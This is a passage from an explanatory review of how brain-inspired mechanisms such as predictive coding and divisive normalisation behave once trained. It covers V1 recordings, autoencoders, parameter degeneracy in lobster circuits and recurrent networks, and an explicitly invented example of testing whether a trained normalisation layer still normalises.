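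The main version of the new network gives each level its own loss and blocks gradients between levels, so each level learns from its own predictions. It matched the brain at least as well as two standard image classifiers. But each level passes up an encoding of its input instead of a prediction error, so the network meets all six requirements without the upward flow of errors that defined the classic theory. When Gütlin and colleagues added explicit subtraction of the prediction, the network matched the brain less well, mainly in higher visual areas. They suggest that subtraction removes information that later levels need.

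Brain-like responses may also depend more on the training objective than on the wiring. *Predictive Coding algorithms induce brain-like responses in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) compared training objectives in a simple recurrent network. Training the network to predict, or to tell real continuations from false ones, produced more signatures of predictive coding than supervised training did, including stronger responses to unexpected input. Such signatures in PredNet are therefore weak evidence that its error units do what their label implies.

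Conversely, a network can minimise prediction errors at every layer and still respond differently from the cortex. When mice see a full-field flash, activity rises in a cascade from lower to higher levels. *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* (2026) reports that errors in a predictive-coding network rose in all layers at once, whereas a network without dedicated error units reproduced the cascade.

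The term "prediction error" can mislead even in a network that follows the equations of predictive coding. In an example from *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, a network received a picture with its correct label, such as "triceratops". The errors were largest at the pixels showing the animal, although the label made those pixels the most predictable. The errors approximated the derivative of the loss, not surprise, so they were large where a change in the picture would affect the loss most.

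## Divisive normalisation learned from recordings of visual cortex

PredNet learned from video frames, and researchers compared it with the brain only afterwards. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021) trained a normalisation model directly on the responses of V1 neurons. Their model is probably the best example of a brain-inspired mechanism that people can read from its trained parameters.

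### Recordings from two macaques

The data came from 166 neurons in two awake macaques. Each monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while greyscale images appeared for 60 milliseconds each, with no gaps. The 7,250 images were 1,450 photographs and four synthetic textures based on each. The images were fully visible only in the central degree of visual angle and faded to grey outside it, so they covered little more than the neurons' receptive fields. The model had to predict how many spikes each neuron fired between 40 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared.

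A neuron's spike count varies even when the same image returns. On average, the image accounted for only 28.5 per cent of the variance in a neuron's count. Burg and colleagues estimated the rest, the noise variance, from repeated presentations and removed it from the score:

score = 1 − (mean squared error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

A perfect model would score 100 per cent, although it could not predict the noise.

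### A trained normalisation pool

The model begins with 32 filters of 13 by 13 pixels. It applies each filter at every position in the image and replaces negative results with zero, which gives a drive y for each filter and position. It then normalises the drives:

zₗ = yₗ^nₗ / (σₗ^nₗ + Σₖ pₖₗ ⟨yₖ^nₖ⟩)

This is the basic normalisation equation with an exponent n for each filter and a separate pool weight pₖₗ for every pair of filters, which makes 32 × 32 = 1,024 pool weights. The weight pₖₗ determines how strongly filter k suppresses filter l. The angle brackets stand for an average over a small patch of positions.

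The model predicts each neuron's response by taking a weighted sum of the normalised values z and passing it through a flexible output function, which in most cases changed the sum only slightly. The weights can't be negative, so the sum never subtracts one filter's response from another's, and one filter can suppress another only through the denominator.

Burg and colleagues trained the filters, exponents, constants, pool weights and final stage together, from random starting values. They used gradient descent to reduce the error in the predicted spike counts, with penalties that favoured smooth filters and a sparse final stage. No term in the loss rewarded normalisation or any particular pattern of pool weights.

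Only part of the model is compact. The filters and the normalisation stage together have about 6,500 parameters. The final stage has more than 130,000, or over 800 for each neuron, though the sparsity penalty pushes many of them towards zero.

### Scores against simpler and deeper models

| Model | Explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| One linear filter per neuron | 16.3% |
| Same model without normalisation | 46.6% |
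| Normalisation with equal pool weights | 48.9% |
| Normalisation with learned pool weights | 49.6% |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 52.3% |

Each score except the first is the average of the ten best training runs, which Burg and colleagues chose by accuracy on separate validation images. The differences between the last four models were statistically significant.

Normalisation adds 3 percentage points and closes about half of the gap to the convolutional network. Most of that gain, 2.3 points, comes from a pool that weights every filter equally, as in Heeger's model. Learning separate weights adds the other 0.7 points.

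The models' behaviour differed more than these small gains would suggest. Burg and colleagues found the striped pattern that most excited each model neuron, overlaid a copy at right angles, and varied the contrast of both. They counted a neuron as showing cross-orientation suppression if the added pattern lowered its response by at least 10 per cent at any combination of contrasts. About half of the neurons in the normalisation model met this criterion, while fewer did in the convolutional network and almost none did in the model without normalisation.

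This is good evidence that the trained stage normalises. The model fitted to opinion ratings in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* failed on a closely related effect, although it also contained a normalisation equation. But the monkeys saw only photographs and textures, so these recordings can't show whether the same neurons in the brain would have been suppressed.

### Preference for similar orientations

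The raw pool weights are not directly comparable, because a large weight on a filter that rarely responds contributes little. Burg and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the average activity it applies to, which gives the normalising input that one filter receives from another.

Filters with a preferred orientation received 1.5 times as much normalising input from filters within 45 degrees of their own preference as from the rest. The input fell gradually as the difference in orientation grew, and filters within 10 degrees contributed 2.3 times as much as those at nearly right angles.

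In the textbook account, all orientations contribute equally to the pool. Earlier experiments mostly supported this, although Burg and colleagues point out that in one of them, three of fourteen cells were suppressed more strongly by patterns near their preferred orientation. Those experiments used simple gratings, often in cats, and the difference in stimuli or species might explain the disagreement.

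The new pattern has a theoretical rationale. Filters with similar preferences tend to be active together in natural images, so a normalisation model designed to remove this redundancy should make them suppress each other most. Experiments in mice also found that individual inhibitory cells strongly inhibit excitatory cells with the same visual preferences. This supports the idea that a similar pattern exists in cortex, but the model's filters are not individual neurons, and its pool weights are not measurements of synapses.

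In Parametric PerceptNet, by contrast, training on human ratings weakened the V1 normalisation's preference for similar orientations. The two models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but this result is a reason not to treat the pool weights of a network trained on ratings as an estimate of those in V1.

### Checks on the fitted pattern

In all ten of the best training runs, filters with similar orientations contributed more to each other's normalisation. The runs started from different random values, so this pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the starting values. However, every run used the same recordings. Fitting the model to each monkey separately would show whether the pattern depends on the particular neurons recorded.

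The equal-weights version predicted the responses less accurately, so the learned weights contain some useful information. Even with equal weights, similar orientations contributed 1.1 times as much as dissimilar ones, because the set of filters was slightly uneven. A small part of the 1.5-fold difference may therefore come from how many filters happened to prefer each orientation.

The filters might also have misrepresented the recorded neurons, for example if the predictions depended mostly on a few filters. Burg and colleagues compared the final stage's weights for each filter and found that all of the filters contributed to a similar degree.

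Surround suppression was a more serious concern, because it is known to depend on orientation. When Burg and colleagues enlarged a grating until it filled the model's input, the response fell by only 1.6 per cent on average from its peak. When they trained versions in which the normalisation pool could extend further across the image, accuracy fell and the weights stayed mostly near the centre. The pattern therefore probably doesn't come from surround suppression.

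These results can't show how far the pool extends in the brain, because the images were too small and the recording window too short to capture much of the surround. *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing* notes that few physiological studies have measured this, and cites recordings from macaque V1 in which the suppressive surround was about three times as wide as the centre.

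Two other explanations remain open. One is that filters normalise themselves. The sum in the denominator includes the filter being normalised, and Burg and colleagues do not mention leaving it out of the comparison. If it was included, a filter's own activity counted as input from an identical orientation. If the filter's weight on itself is also large, part of the apparent preference for similar orientations is a response that levels off as the filter's own drive grows. Recomputing the ratios without the 32 self-weights would show whether this is the case.

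The pool weights might also reflect a mechanism that the equation doesn't include. *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3* compared two models of suppression from the surround. In one, units with similar preferences suppress each other most. In the other, suppression is strongest when the image has one dominant orientation, whether or not the unit prefers it. Both captured the stronger normalisation that uniform patterns such as gratings produce. The equation for V1 has no term for a dominant orientation, so the trained model could represent such an effect only indirectly. The convolutional network's higher score confirms that the equation leaves out something about V1, but we can't tell from the score what is missing.

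The pool weights still describe exactly how the filters suppress each other in the model, but it is uncertain whether V1 works the same way.

### DivNormEI and contrast-invariant tuning

*Bio-Inspired Learnable Divisive Normalization for ANNs* (Veerabadran, Raina and de Sa, 2021) trains a normalisation layer on tasks instead of recordings. The layer, DivNormEI, divides responses by activity within the same feature (the output of one filter across the image). It also has linear connections through which different features excite or inhibit each other. Training sets the strengths of all these interactions.

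The layer was trained without human labels as part of a network that compresses images and then decodes them. Its units developed contrast-invariant tuning, which simple cells in V1 also have. When the contrast of a grating changes, a unit's responses to all orientations grow or shrink by the same factor, so its tuning curve keeps the same shape. In a separate image classifier, DivNormEI improved accuracy and let the network learn from fewer examples.

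Contrast-invariant tuning is weaker evidence of normalisation than cross-orientation suppression. A layer that multiplies its input by a constant also preserves the shape of a tuning curve, so the flattened layer in Parametric PerceptNet would show contrast-invariant tuning too. Responses that level off as contrast rises would be stronger evidence.

The division in DivNormEI may not be what makes its tuning invariant to contrast. In the textbook explanation, the pool covers all orientations, so it stays the same when a grating rotates. If the pool contains only the unit's own feature, it rises and falls with the unit's drive. For example, if the layer computes y = x / (1 + x), drives of 1 for the preferred orientation and 0.5 for another give responses of 0.50 and 0.33, so the second response is 67 per cent of the first. At a tenth of the contrast, the drives are 0.1 and 0.05, and the second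 response is 52 per cent of the first. Division within one feature therefore broadens the tuning curve at high contrast, and something else, such as the linear connections between features, would have to compensate.

The dissertation that includes this work, *Comparing human and machine visual perception* (Veerabadran, 2024), compares tuning before and after normalisation. This can show whether the layer as a whole affects tuning, but disabling the division and the linear connections separately would show which of them is responsible.

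### Normalisation in a variational autoencoder

Normalisation can also develop in a network that has no normalisation equation. In a 2025 conference abstract, *Divisive normalization underlying efficient inference in a deep generative model account*, Martos, Catoni and colleagues looked for it in a variational autoencoder trained on natural images.

A variational autoencoder has two parts. The encoder receives an image and estimates a set of hidden causes, called latent variables, with a mean and an uncertainty for each. The decoder tries to rebuild the image from values drawn from these estimates. The loss is

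L = reconstruction error + β × distance from the prior

The prior is a fixed distribution that the latent variables should follow before the encoder processes an image, and β sets how strongly the loss penalises departures from it.

Martos and colleagues found only limited evidence of normalisation in a standard variational autoencoder. They then turned one latent variable into a scaling variable, which multiplies the combined contribution of all the others. After training, this variable followed image contrast, and the encoder showed several signs of divisive normalisation.

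The same eight researchers give the details in a full paper, Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*. If z is the list of ordinary latent variables, A the decoder's weights and s the scaling variable, the two versions rebuild an image as

standard: A z

with scaling: s · A z

Both versions had the same total number of latent variables and were trained on the same images. Changing the decoder also changed what the encoder had to learn. If the contrast of a picture doubles, the standard version has to increase the values in z. The other version can double s and leave z unchanged, but its encoder then has to divide out the contrast to find z.

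The mathematics for a simplified case makes the link to normalisation clearer. Let u be the list of latent values that would best rebuild the image without scaling. When the contrast is well above the noise, the equations of Catoni and colleagues give

zᵢ = uᵢ / s

s² (D + log s) = Σⱼ uⱼ²

where D is the number of ordinary latent variables. If D is large, log s hardly matters, and so

zᵢ ≈ uᵢ / √(Σⱼ uⱼ² / D)

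Each value is divided by the pooled activity of all the values, weighted equally. *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes the older statistical model behind this idea, the Gaussian scale mixture, in which a shared variable multiplies a group of Gaussian variables. Inferring the Gaussian variables from the products also leads to an operation similar to divisive normalisation.

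To see whether the trained encoder behaved this way, Catoni and colleagues calculated how a purely linear filter would respond for each latent variable. For each image, they plotted the encoder's estimates against these linear responses, so that a shallower slope meant stronger suppression. As the latent variables became more active, the slope became shallower in the encoder with the scaling variable and steeper in the one without it. They also fitted a normalisation equation to both encoders and obtained larger pool weights for the version with scaling.

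These pool weights are parameters of an equation that summarises the encoder's behaviour, whereas the weights in the V1 model are part of the model itself. Another limitation is that the evidence comes from comparing images, in which contrast and activity tend to rise together. A stronger test would be to change the activity of some units directly and measure the effect on others.

*Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) instead derives a form of divisive normalisation from the equations that a network uses to infer its latent variables. The network responds later to low-contrast gratings than to high-contrast ones, as V1 neurons do. The paper describes normalisation as the likely cause, but the delay alone doesn't establish that.

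### Possible reasons for the readable pool

Unlike networks whose mechanisms lost their intended roles, the V1 model is small, learned from the responses of many neurons, and has pool weights that can be inspected directly.

Small size can't be enough to keep a model interpretable. The fully trained version of Parametric PerceptNet had only about a sixth as many parameters as the V1 model's filters and normalisation stage, yet it lost its yellow–blue channel. Burg and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of size when they extended the normalisation pool across space. These larger models predicted less accurately, but their weights still formed a recognisable pattern.

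The training target has better experimental support, because an unconstrained network recovered biological-looking filters when Vila-Tomás and colleagues trained it on another network's responses. Although noisy, the V1 recordings also provide far more information than ratings do. If every neuron was recorded for every image, the training set had about 770,000 neuron-image pairs, compared with 1,700 ratings in TID2008.

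Training a network to predict neural recordings does not by itself make it interpretable. The three-layer convolutional network was trained on the same recordings and predicted them better than the V1 model, and some of its units showed cross-orientation suppression, but it has no identifiable normalisation pool. The difference comes from the architecture. The V1 model's equation has only one place for suppression between filters, and the final stage cannot introduce it because negative weights are not allowed there. This restriction may matter as much as the model's size, but Burg and colleagues did not test the model without it.

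Inspecting a mechanism directly can reveal whether it still performs its intended role, as with Parametric PerceptNet's colour layer, but does not ensure that it will.

The autoencoders give the most controlled evidence for another explanation, that training produces normalisation when normalising helps reduce the loss. The two versions used the same data and had almost the same structure, but normalisation was typical only of the version whose decoder separated contrast from content. None of these studies trained the V1 model's exact equation, with the same constraints, on both neural responses and an ordinary task such as classification. Doing so would separate the effect of the training target from that of the architecture.

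## Why good behaviour does not fix the internal mechanism

A training loss usually depends on a network's parameters only through the network's outputs. If two sets of parameters give the same output for every input, they therefore have the same loss on any training data. Only a penalty on the parameters, such as the V1 model's sparsity penalty, could give them different losses. Normalisation layers and the linear layers around them allow many pairs of equivalent parameter sets.

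### Rescaling

Suppose that the layer before a normalisation layer multiplies all its outputs by a positive factor k. The drive x becomes kx. The pool is a weighted sum of the same outputs, so it becomes k · pool. If training also changes b to kb, then

y = kx / (kb + k · pool) = x / (b + pool)

and the response is the same as before. With x = 2, pool = 4 and b = 1, the response is 2/5, or 0.4. With a factor of 10 it is 20/50, which is also 0.4. In the version with squares and a square root, b has to grow by k² instead.

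A trained constant of 10 doesn't necessarily mean weaker normalisation than a constant of 1. The strength depends on pool/(b + pool), where b is the constant. This fraction is 0.8 when b is 1 and the pool is 4, and also when b is 10 and the pool is 40. If b rises to 10 while the pool stays at 4, the fraction drops to 0.29 and the layer normalises less. The constant is less ambiguous in a network's first layer, because training can't rescale the input image.

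The pool weights can also be rescaled without changing the network's output. Multiplying both b and the pool weights by k divides the response by k, and the next linear layer can undo that by multiplying its weights on that response by k.

Vila-Tomás and colleagues warn that training may oscillate, amplifying one layer and attenuating another without changing anything important. They controlled the scale of the centre-surround filters, the Gabor filters and the V1 pool weights, but not of every layer, to keep the network comparable with the original PerceptNet.

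### Exchanging work between layers

Two adjacent linear layers can exchange more than scale. Let the first compute h = Ax and the second y = Bh. For any invertible matrix M, replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹. The output is

B M⁻¹ M A x = B A x

as before. For example, suppose the first layer recodes red and green as a sum, R + G, and a difference, R − G, and the second passes on the sum and doubles the difference. If M is the inverse of A, the first layer passes R and G through unchanged, and the second computes R + G and 2R − 2G in one step. The outputs are identical, but the colour recoding has moved out of the layer labelled "colour". This is feature spreading in its simplest form.

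With three channels, M has nine free entries, the same as the number of weights in the colour layer of Parametric PerceptNet. If an unconstrained linear layer directly followed the colour layer, we could learn nothing about those nine weights from the network's outputs except whether they form an invertible matrix.

In practice, a non-linear step usually separates the linear layers. Normalisation is such a step, but when the pool is small compared with b,

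x / (b + pool) ≈ (x / b) · (1 − pool / b)

so the layer roughly divides by b, and the exchange works across it with an error of about pool/b. In the example below, the pool is the sum of the sizes of two drives. The "with mixing" column shows what happens if the layer before the normalisation mixes the drives into their sum and difference, and the layer after it separates them again.

| Drives | b | Without mixing | With mixing | Change |
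|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 100 | 0.0194 and 0.0097 | 0.0192 and 0.0096 | −1% |
| 2 and 0 | 100 | 0.0196 and 0 | 0.0192 and 0 | −2% |
| 2 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.65 and 0.32 | 0.49 and 0.24 | −24% |
| 2 and 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 and 0 | 0.49 and 0 | −49% |

With the small constant, the error is large and differs between inputs, so no fixed weights in the next layer can correct it. Strong normalisation therefore helps keep each channel's function in its own layer. If training flattens a normalisation layer, the linear layers on either side can exchange functions more easily, which may be one reason why flattened layers and displaced functions appear together in the unconstrained image-quality network. That network also keeps only the largest value in each small block after its colour layer, which would make an exchange there less exact.

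The one exception is a pool that adds up squared drives with equal weights. Rotating the channels leaves this pool unchanged, so the exchange is exact however small b is. If the weights are unequal, rotation generally changes the pool.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) similarly observe in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that mechanisms in trained networks generally do not map neatly onto single neurons or layers. They therefore look for mechanisms across all of a network's parameters, where one mechanism can span several layers.

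### One score per picture

Some parameter changes leave a network's outputs the same on the training examples but not on other inputs. Near a trained solution, a small change Δθ in the P parameters changes the predictions for N training examples by approximately J Δθ, where J is the N × P matrix of the predictions' derivatives with respect to the parameters. At least P − N independent directions of change therefore leave all N predictions the same, to first order. The unconstrained image-quality network has 7,598,852 parameters and 1,700 training ratings, so it has at least 7,597,152 such directions.

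When the same network must copy another network's final responses, five 500-by-400-pixel pictures give it more targets than it has parameters, although many of the targets are redundant.

Distances also constrain a network less than separate responses do. If two pictures differ by 3 in one output channel and 4 in another, the distance between them is 5. Differences of 5 and 0 give the same distance. More generally, for any rotation Q of the list of outputs,

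‖Q f(original) − Q f(damaged)‖ = ‖f(original) − f(damaged)‖

A network trained on ratings could mix its channels for vertical and horizontal stripes without raising its loss, if its last layer were unconstrained. The same mixing would raise the loss of a network trained to copy each channel.

Training a network to copy the final responses still can't rule out changes in one inner layer that another layer exactly offsets, because the final responses stay the same. Something else must have helped the unconstrained network to recover centre-surround and Gabor-like filters. The teacher's normalisation may have done so. It kept its preset, non-linear form, so a student with its channels mixed at those layers would have produced different responses. Nobody has tested this. Braun and colleagues face the same problem when they train parameter components to reproduce a network's outputs. In some cases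 they also train hidden activations to match, because the components might otherwise reach the same outputs by different computations.

Vila-Tomás and colleagues conjecture that their networks drifted because predicting ratings is "not demanding enough to constrain deep models". The count of free directions supports this for the unconstrained version, but not for the fully trained one, which has only 1,062 parameters for the same 1,700 ratings. In that version, the preset values predicted the ratings much less well than the trained values did.

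### Tasks that do not need the mechanism

Normalisation matters only if the pool varies. If the pool is 4 for every training input, a layer with b = 1 always divides by 5, and so does a layer with b = 5 and pool weights of zero. Training can produce either layer. Even if the pool varies, the variation may have little to do with the right answer.

Vila-Tomás and colleagues suggest that the fully trained version's brightness layer compressed bright values less than the preset layer did because the compression "may not be relevant to solve the training set". The loss may even favour weaker compression, since some of the damage in that set changes the brightness, and a layer that evens out brightness would partly hide those changes.

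They explain the final gains of the partly trained version in a similar way. Training almost removed the colour channels, because the database contains very few colour distortions. It also boosted fine detail, which human vision does not do. The damage in the database is mainly fine-grained, and the network's two pooling steps had already removed much of the fine detail, so the gains partly compensate for that loss.

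Whether a network needs a given component can also depend on the training run. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) trained recurrent networks on three tasks, with three random starts each, then removed selected couplings between patterns of activity. Some removals caused little loss because the couplings avoided the directions of activity that the task used. But no coupling was safe to remove in every case, so a component that can be removed from one trained network with little loss may be needed in another.

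### Harmless and real differences

A difference between two networks is harmless if they do the same thing for every input and differ only in the scale or numbering of their parts. The three layers below have the same response to a drive of 2 when the pool is 4, although everything in the second is ten times larger. Their responses no longer match when the neighbours' activity doubles.

| Layer | Response at first | Response after neighbours double |
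|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| All inputs and b multiplied by 10 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| b = 5, pool weights of zero | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The rescaled layer still normalises exactly as the original does, but the layer with no pool weights performs a different computation, even if the difference never shows up on the training data.

An exchange between layers is harmless if only the network's outputs matter, but it changes how a particular layer must be explained, because that layer now does a different job. The colour layer of the fully trained image-quality network lost a channel, which is more serious because no exchange with a later layer can undo the loss.

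### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured degeneracy by counting the working solutions in a model of the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that drives muscles in a lobster's stomach. The neurons fire in bursts, in a fixed order that repeats about every 1.5 seconds.

Their model had three neurons and seven synapses. They simulated every combination of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, 20,250,000 circuits in all. The synapse strengths ranged from no connection to one strong enough to almost fix the receiving cell's voltage.

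The bursts came in the right order in 4,047,375 circuits, or 20 per cent. Prinz and colleagues then compared these circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. Of these, 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the original total, fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on all 15 measures. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons and, for six of the seven synapses, every strength tested.

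The seventh synapse, from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits, although the range tested went up to 100 nanosiemens. This synapse is also weak in real lobsters. We can therefore infer a good deal about its strength from the rhythm, but very little about the strength of any other synapse on its own.

Stricter matching narrowed the range of synaptic strengths less than one might expect. Prinz and colleagues picked three successful circuits and, for each, collected the circuits that differed from it by less than 10 per cent on all 15 measures. The resulting groups contained 207 to 633 circuits, and the strengths of most synapses still covered the full range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a later database, built with a different model, in which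 seven of 15 parameters covered more than 94 per cent of their allowed range even among circuits with closely matched timing.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, challenged the conclusion that real circuits vary this much and discussed whether databases of models are suited to the question. Prinz and colleagues also acknowledge that real circuits must work under many chemical modulators, which could rule out some of the solutions. These objections matter less for artificial networks, where the equations are known exactly. A more relevant limitation is that the circuits in the database were not trained. The database shows which solutions exist, but gradient descent might reach only a few of them.

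Most of these differences can't be harmless rescalings, because a synapse of zero strength is a missing connection. The differences can also become visible when conditions change. According to *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), neurons with very different parameters can behave equivalently in isolation but respond unpredictably to the same disturbance.

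### Recurrent networks trained to the same accuracy

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* that trained networks also show degeneracy, meaning that networks with similar performance on a task can have very different internal solutions. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: remembering the last signal on each input channel, comparing two pulses across a delay, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and tracking a position from speed and direction. Each condition had 50 networks with different random initializations, and training stopped soon after a network reached a set error, so all of them performed about equally well.

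Huang and colleagues compared the networks in three ways. To compare activity, they fitted a linear rule that predicted each network's next state from its current one, then measured how much two networks' rules differed after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. To compare weights, they renumbered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, then measured the remaining distance between their recurrent weights. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial, or of the delay between pulses, and measured how much the errors varied across networks.

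| What increased | Activity | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties favouring simpler weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal responses instead of reusing the random ones it started with.

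The distances between the networks' weights include some differences that do not affect the networks' outputs. For example, reversing the sign of one unit's activity, its constant, and its weights to and from other units changes no output, and renumbering the units does not remove this difference. Harder tasks also moved the weights further from their starting values, and distances between networks tend to grow if the weights become larger. The networks' computations may therefore have diverged less than their weights did.

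Training led wider networks to solutions that were more alike on every measure, even though having more parameters makes more solutions possible. Huang and colleagues held the strength of feature learning constant in this experiment, and note that activity can become more varied with width if they don't.

Some parts of a network's organisation can also vary more between training runs than others. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the group of units that produced one slow rhythm stayed largely separate in every run, while the relations between the groups for three other rhythms varied. A single run would not have shown which part of the organisation was consistent.

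### Whether stronger tasks and more data force convergence

Degeneracy may arise because the tasks are too easy. According to Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, fewer networks can do a harder task, so the successful ones should resemble one another. Huang and colleagues provide direct evidence for this. When they added input and output channels to any of the four tasks, the networks' activity became more alike. In the two-pulse task, activity also became more alike when they lengthened the delay or required the network to report the size of the difference as well as its sign.

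Harder tasks made the networks' activity more similar, though not identical, but made their weights less similar, so this does little to help people who infer a network's mechanism from its weights. Stronger feature learning made activity on the training task converge, but errors on longer trials became more varied, so networks that agree on familiar inputs may still differ on others.

The similarity may also come from the training method. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised networks for resembling solutions already found, and obtained networks that solved the same tasks with different dynamics, which ordinary training had missed.

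Even if all the networks converged perfectly, they might not converge on the intended role. If a task doesn't need normalisation, a harder version of it may lead every network to the same flattened layer. The fully trained image-quality network lost a colour channel, which may be a similar case.

More data from inside the system is a different remedy, and the evidence for it is stronger. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied networks whose wiring is known from a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. They used a teacher network to stand in for the brain and gave a student network the same wiring, but no information about properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as their gains. The preprint, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that wiring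 alone often does not determine the dynamics of a network that performs a given task.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar then trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons. The student predicted the activity of the other neurons well above chance, including in networks built from two fruit-fly circuits. The number of recorded neurons it needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. Without the wiring, recordings from a few neurons were not enough. The result applies to students that share the teacher's wiring and form of equation. Researchers know much less than that about most brains.

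The number of mechanisms that can explain a behaviour also depends on how closely a model has to match it. *ApproxBrain* (2026) looked for the smallest sets of neurons that could reproduce the behaviour of a simulated circuit with measured wiring. It found only one smallest set at an error tolerance of 0.05, but at least three at 0.10, each with 148 or 149 neurons. A claim that a circuit has a unique mechanism is therefore incomplete without the tolerance, and further searching could still find more sets.

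*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* shows that models of the fly's visual system predicted neural activity better with both the full wiring and training on a task than with only one of them. Models given only the connections between cell types predicted neural activity poorly, even after training on the task. Models with the full wiring but random values for the other parameters correctly predicted whether cells preferred light or dark, but not which direction of motion they preferred.

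## How to test whether a trained mechanism does its intended job

Many different internal mechanisms can produce a good task score, so finding out what a trained mechanism does requires measurements inside the network. These measurements are easy to misread, especially if nobody has said in advance what results the intended mechanism should produce.

### A prediction that could fail

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that AI researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely say before training what they expect a model to do. Designers who borrow a mechanism from the brain should predict how its units will respond. "The layer will normalise" is too vague to test. A better prediction is that if the activity of a unit's neighbours doubles while its own drive stays the same, its response will fall by at least 25 per cent on typical inputs. The designers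 should also say what result would prove them wrong, such as a median fall below 10 per cent in most training runs. Anything in between would count as weak normalisation.

Researchers can take the 25 per cent threshold from the preset version of the layer or from recordings of neurons. Without a threshold, they may be tempted to pick whichever test the layer passes. Contrast-invariant tuning, for example, would be a bad test because even a flattened layer has it.

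The designers then train several versions of the network. In one, the mechanism keeps its preset values and only the other layers learn. In a partly frozen version, training can change the constant but not the pool weights, or the reverse. In the fully trained version, everything can change. The Parametric PerceptNet study made this kind of comparison by freezing one layer after another. Biderman and colleagues note that even high-level findings can depend on the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights, so the designers need to train each version with several seeds.

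If the preset and fully trained versions are equally accurate, the task allows the intended role but doesn't require it. If the preset version is less accurate, either a different role gives a lower loss or the preset values are wrong in detail. Training the mechanism from both biological and arbitrary starting values also helps. If both starts lead to the same behaviour, the task and the architecture probably determine it. If the behaviour depends on the starting values, the loss has done little to constrain it.

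### An invented normalisation layer

Suppose that a network classifies photographs with 90 per cent accuracy, and that one of its layers computes

y = x / (b + pool)

where the pool is the summed activity of the unit and its neighbours. All the numbers in this example are invented. On ordinary photographs the pool runs from 1 to 3, with an average of 2. The preset value of b is 0.5, and training has raised it to 40. The denominator therefore runs from 41 to 43 in the trained layer, compared with 1.5 to 3.5 in the preset one. Across five random starts, b ends up between 30 and 55, and the preset version of the network is just as accurate.

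*In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* reports a very similar case in a real model. When a brightness layer and a later layer were fitted together to human ratings, the fit improved, but the brightness layer's constant became so large that the layer was almost linear. One reason the paper suggests is that the pictures in the database covered too small a range of brightness to need a stronger non-linearity.

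**Inspecting parameters.** The quickest test is to print the constant and the pool weights and compare them with their starting values. A pool weight of exactly zero means that connection contributes nothing. A constant that has grown 80-fold, to 40, looks suspicious, but rescaling the previous layer could have enlarged the pool by the same factor. The pool weights are more misleading because they are all still 1, so a plot of them would show an intact pool even though the constant is so large that the pool has little effect.

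**Measuring the denominator.** The next step is to run a few thousand real pictures through the network and record the denominator, b + pool, for every unit. In the trained layer, its range is about 5 per cent of its average. Of the tests that can detect the flat layer, this one takes the least work. Rescaling doesn't change the percentage, so it can't hide the problem.

Even a denominator that varies a lot may not be doing its intended job, because the variation may come entirely from the unit's own drive. In that case, the unit's response levels off but its neighbours have no influence on it. Measuring the range again with the unit's own activity left out of the pool would reveal this.

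**Response curves.** Here the experimenter controls the input. To test contrast, they raise one unit's drive from 0.5 to 2 while its neighbours are silent. The preset layer's response grows 1.6-fold, while the trained layer's grows 3.9-fold, almost matching the fourfold increase in drive. To test masking, they hold the drive at 1 and add a second pattern that raises the pool by 2. The response falls by 57 per cent in the preset layer but by only 5 per cent in the trained one.

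The experimenter has to measure both curves at the layer itself, because suppression measured several layers later may have another cause. This happened in the convolutional network that showed cross-orientation suppression without any normalisation pool.

Repeating a picture, the equivalent test for temporal adaptation, is useless here because a layer without memory gives the same response every time. For mechanisms with memory, the experimenter should record activity at every time step and compare repeated with unrepeated pictures, because networks with lateral recurrence responded less to repeated pictures even as their overall activity rose.

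**Removing the mechanism.** The obvious way to remove normalisation is to delete the division, so that y = x. The next layer then receives inputs about 42 times larger than those it was trained on, and accuracy falls to 12 per cent. The network depends only on the scale of these inputs, but the drop could easily be mistaken for dependence on normalisation.

A fairer test replaces the denominator with its average, 42. No response on ordinary photographs changes by more than about 2.5 per cent, and accuracy stays at 90 per cent. Divisive normalisation is meant to work through variation in the denominator, but here that variation contributed nothing to accuracy. In the preset version, replacing the denominator with its average of 2.5 lowers accuracy to 71 per cent.

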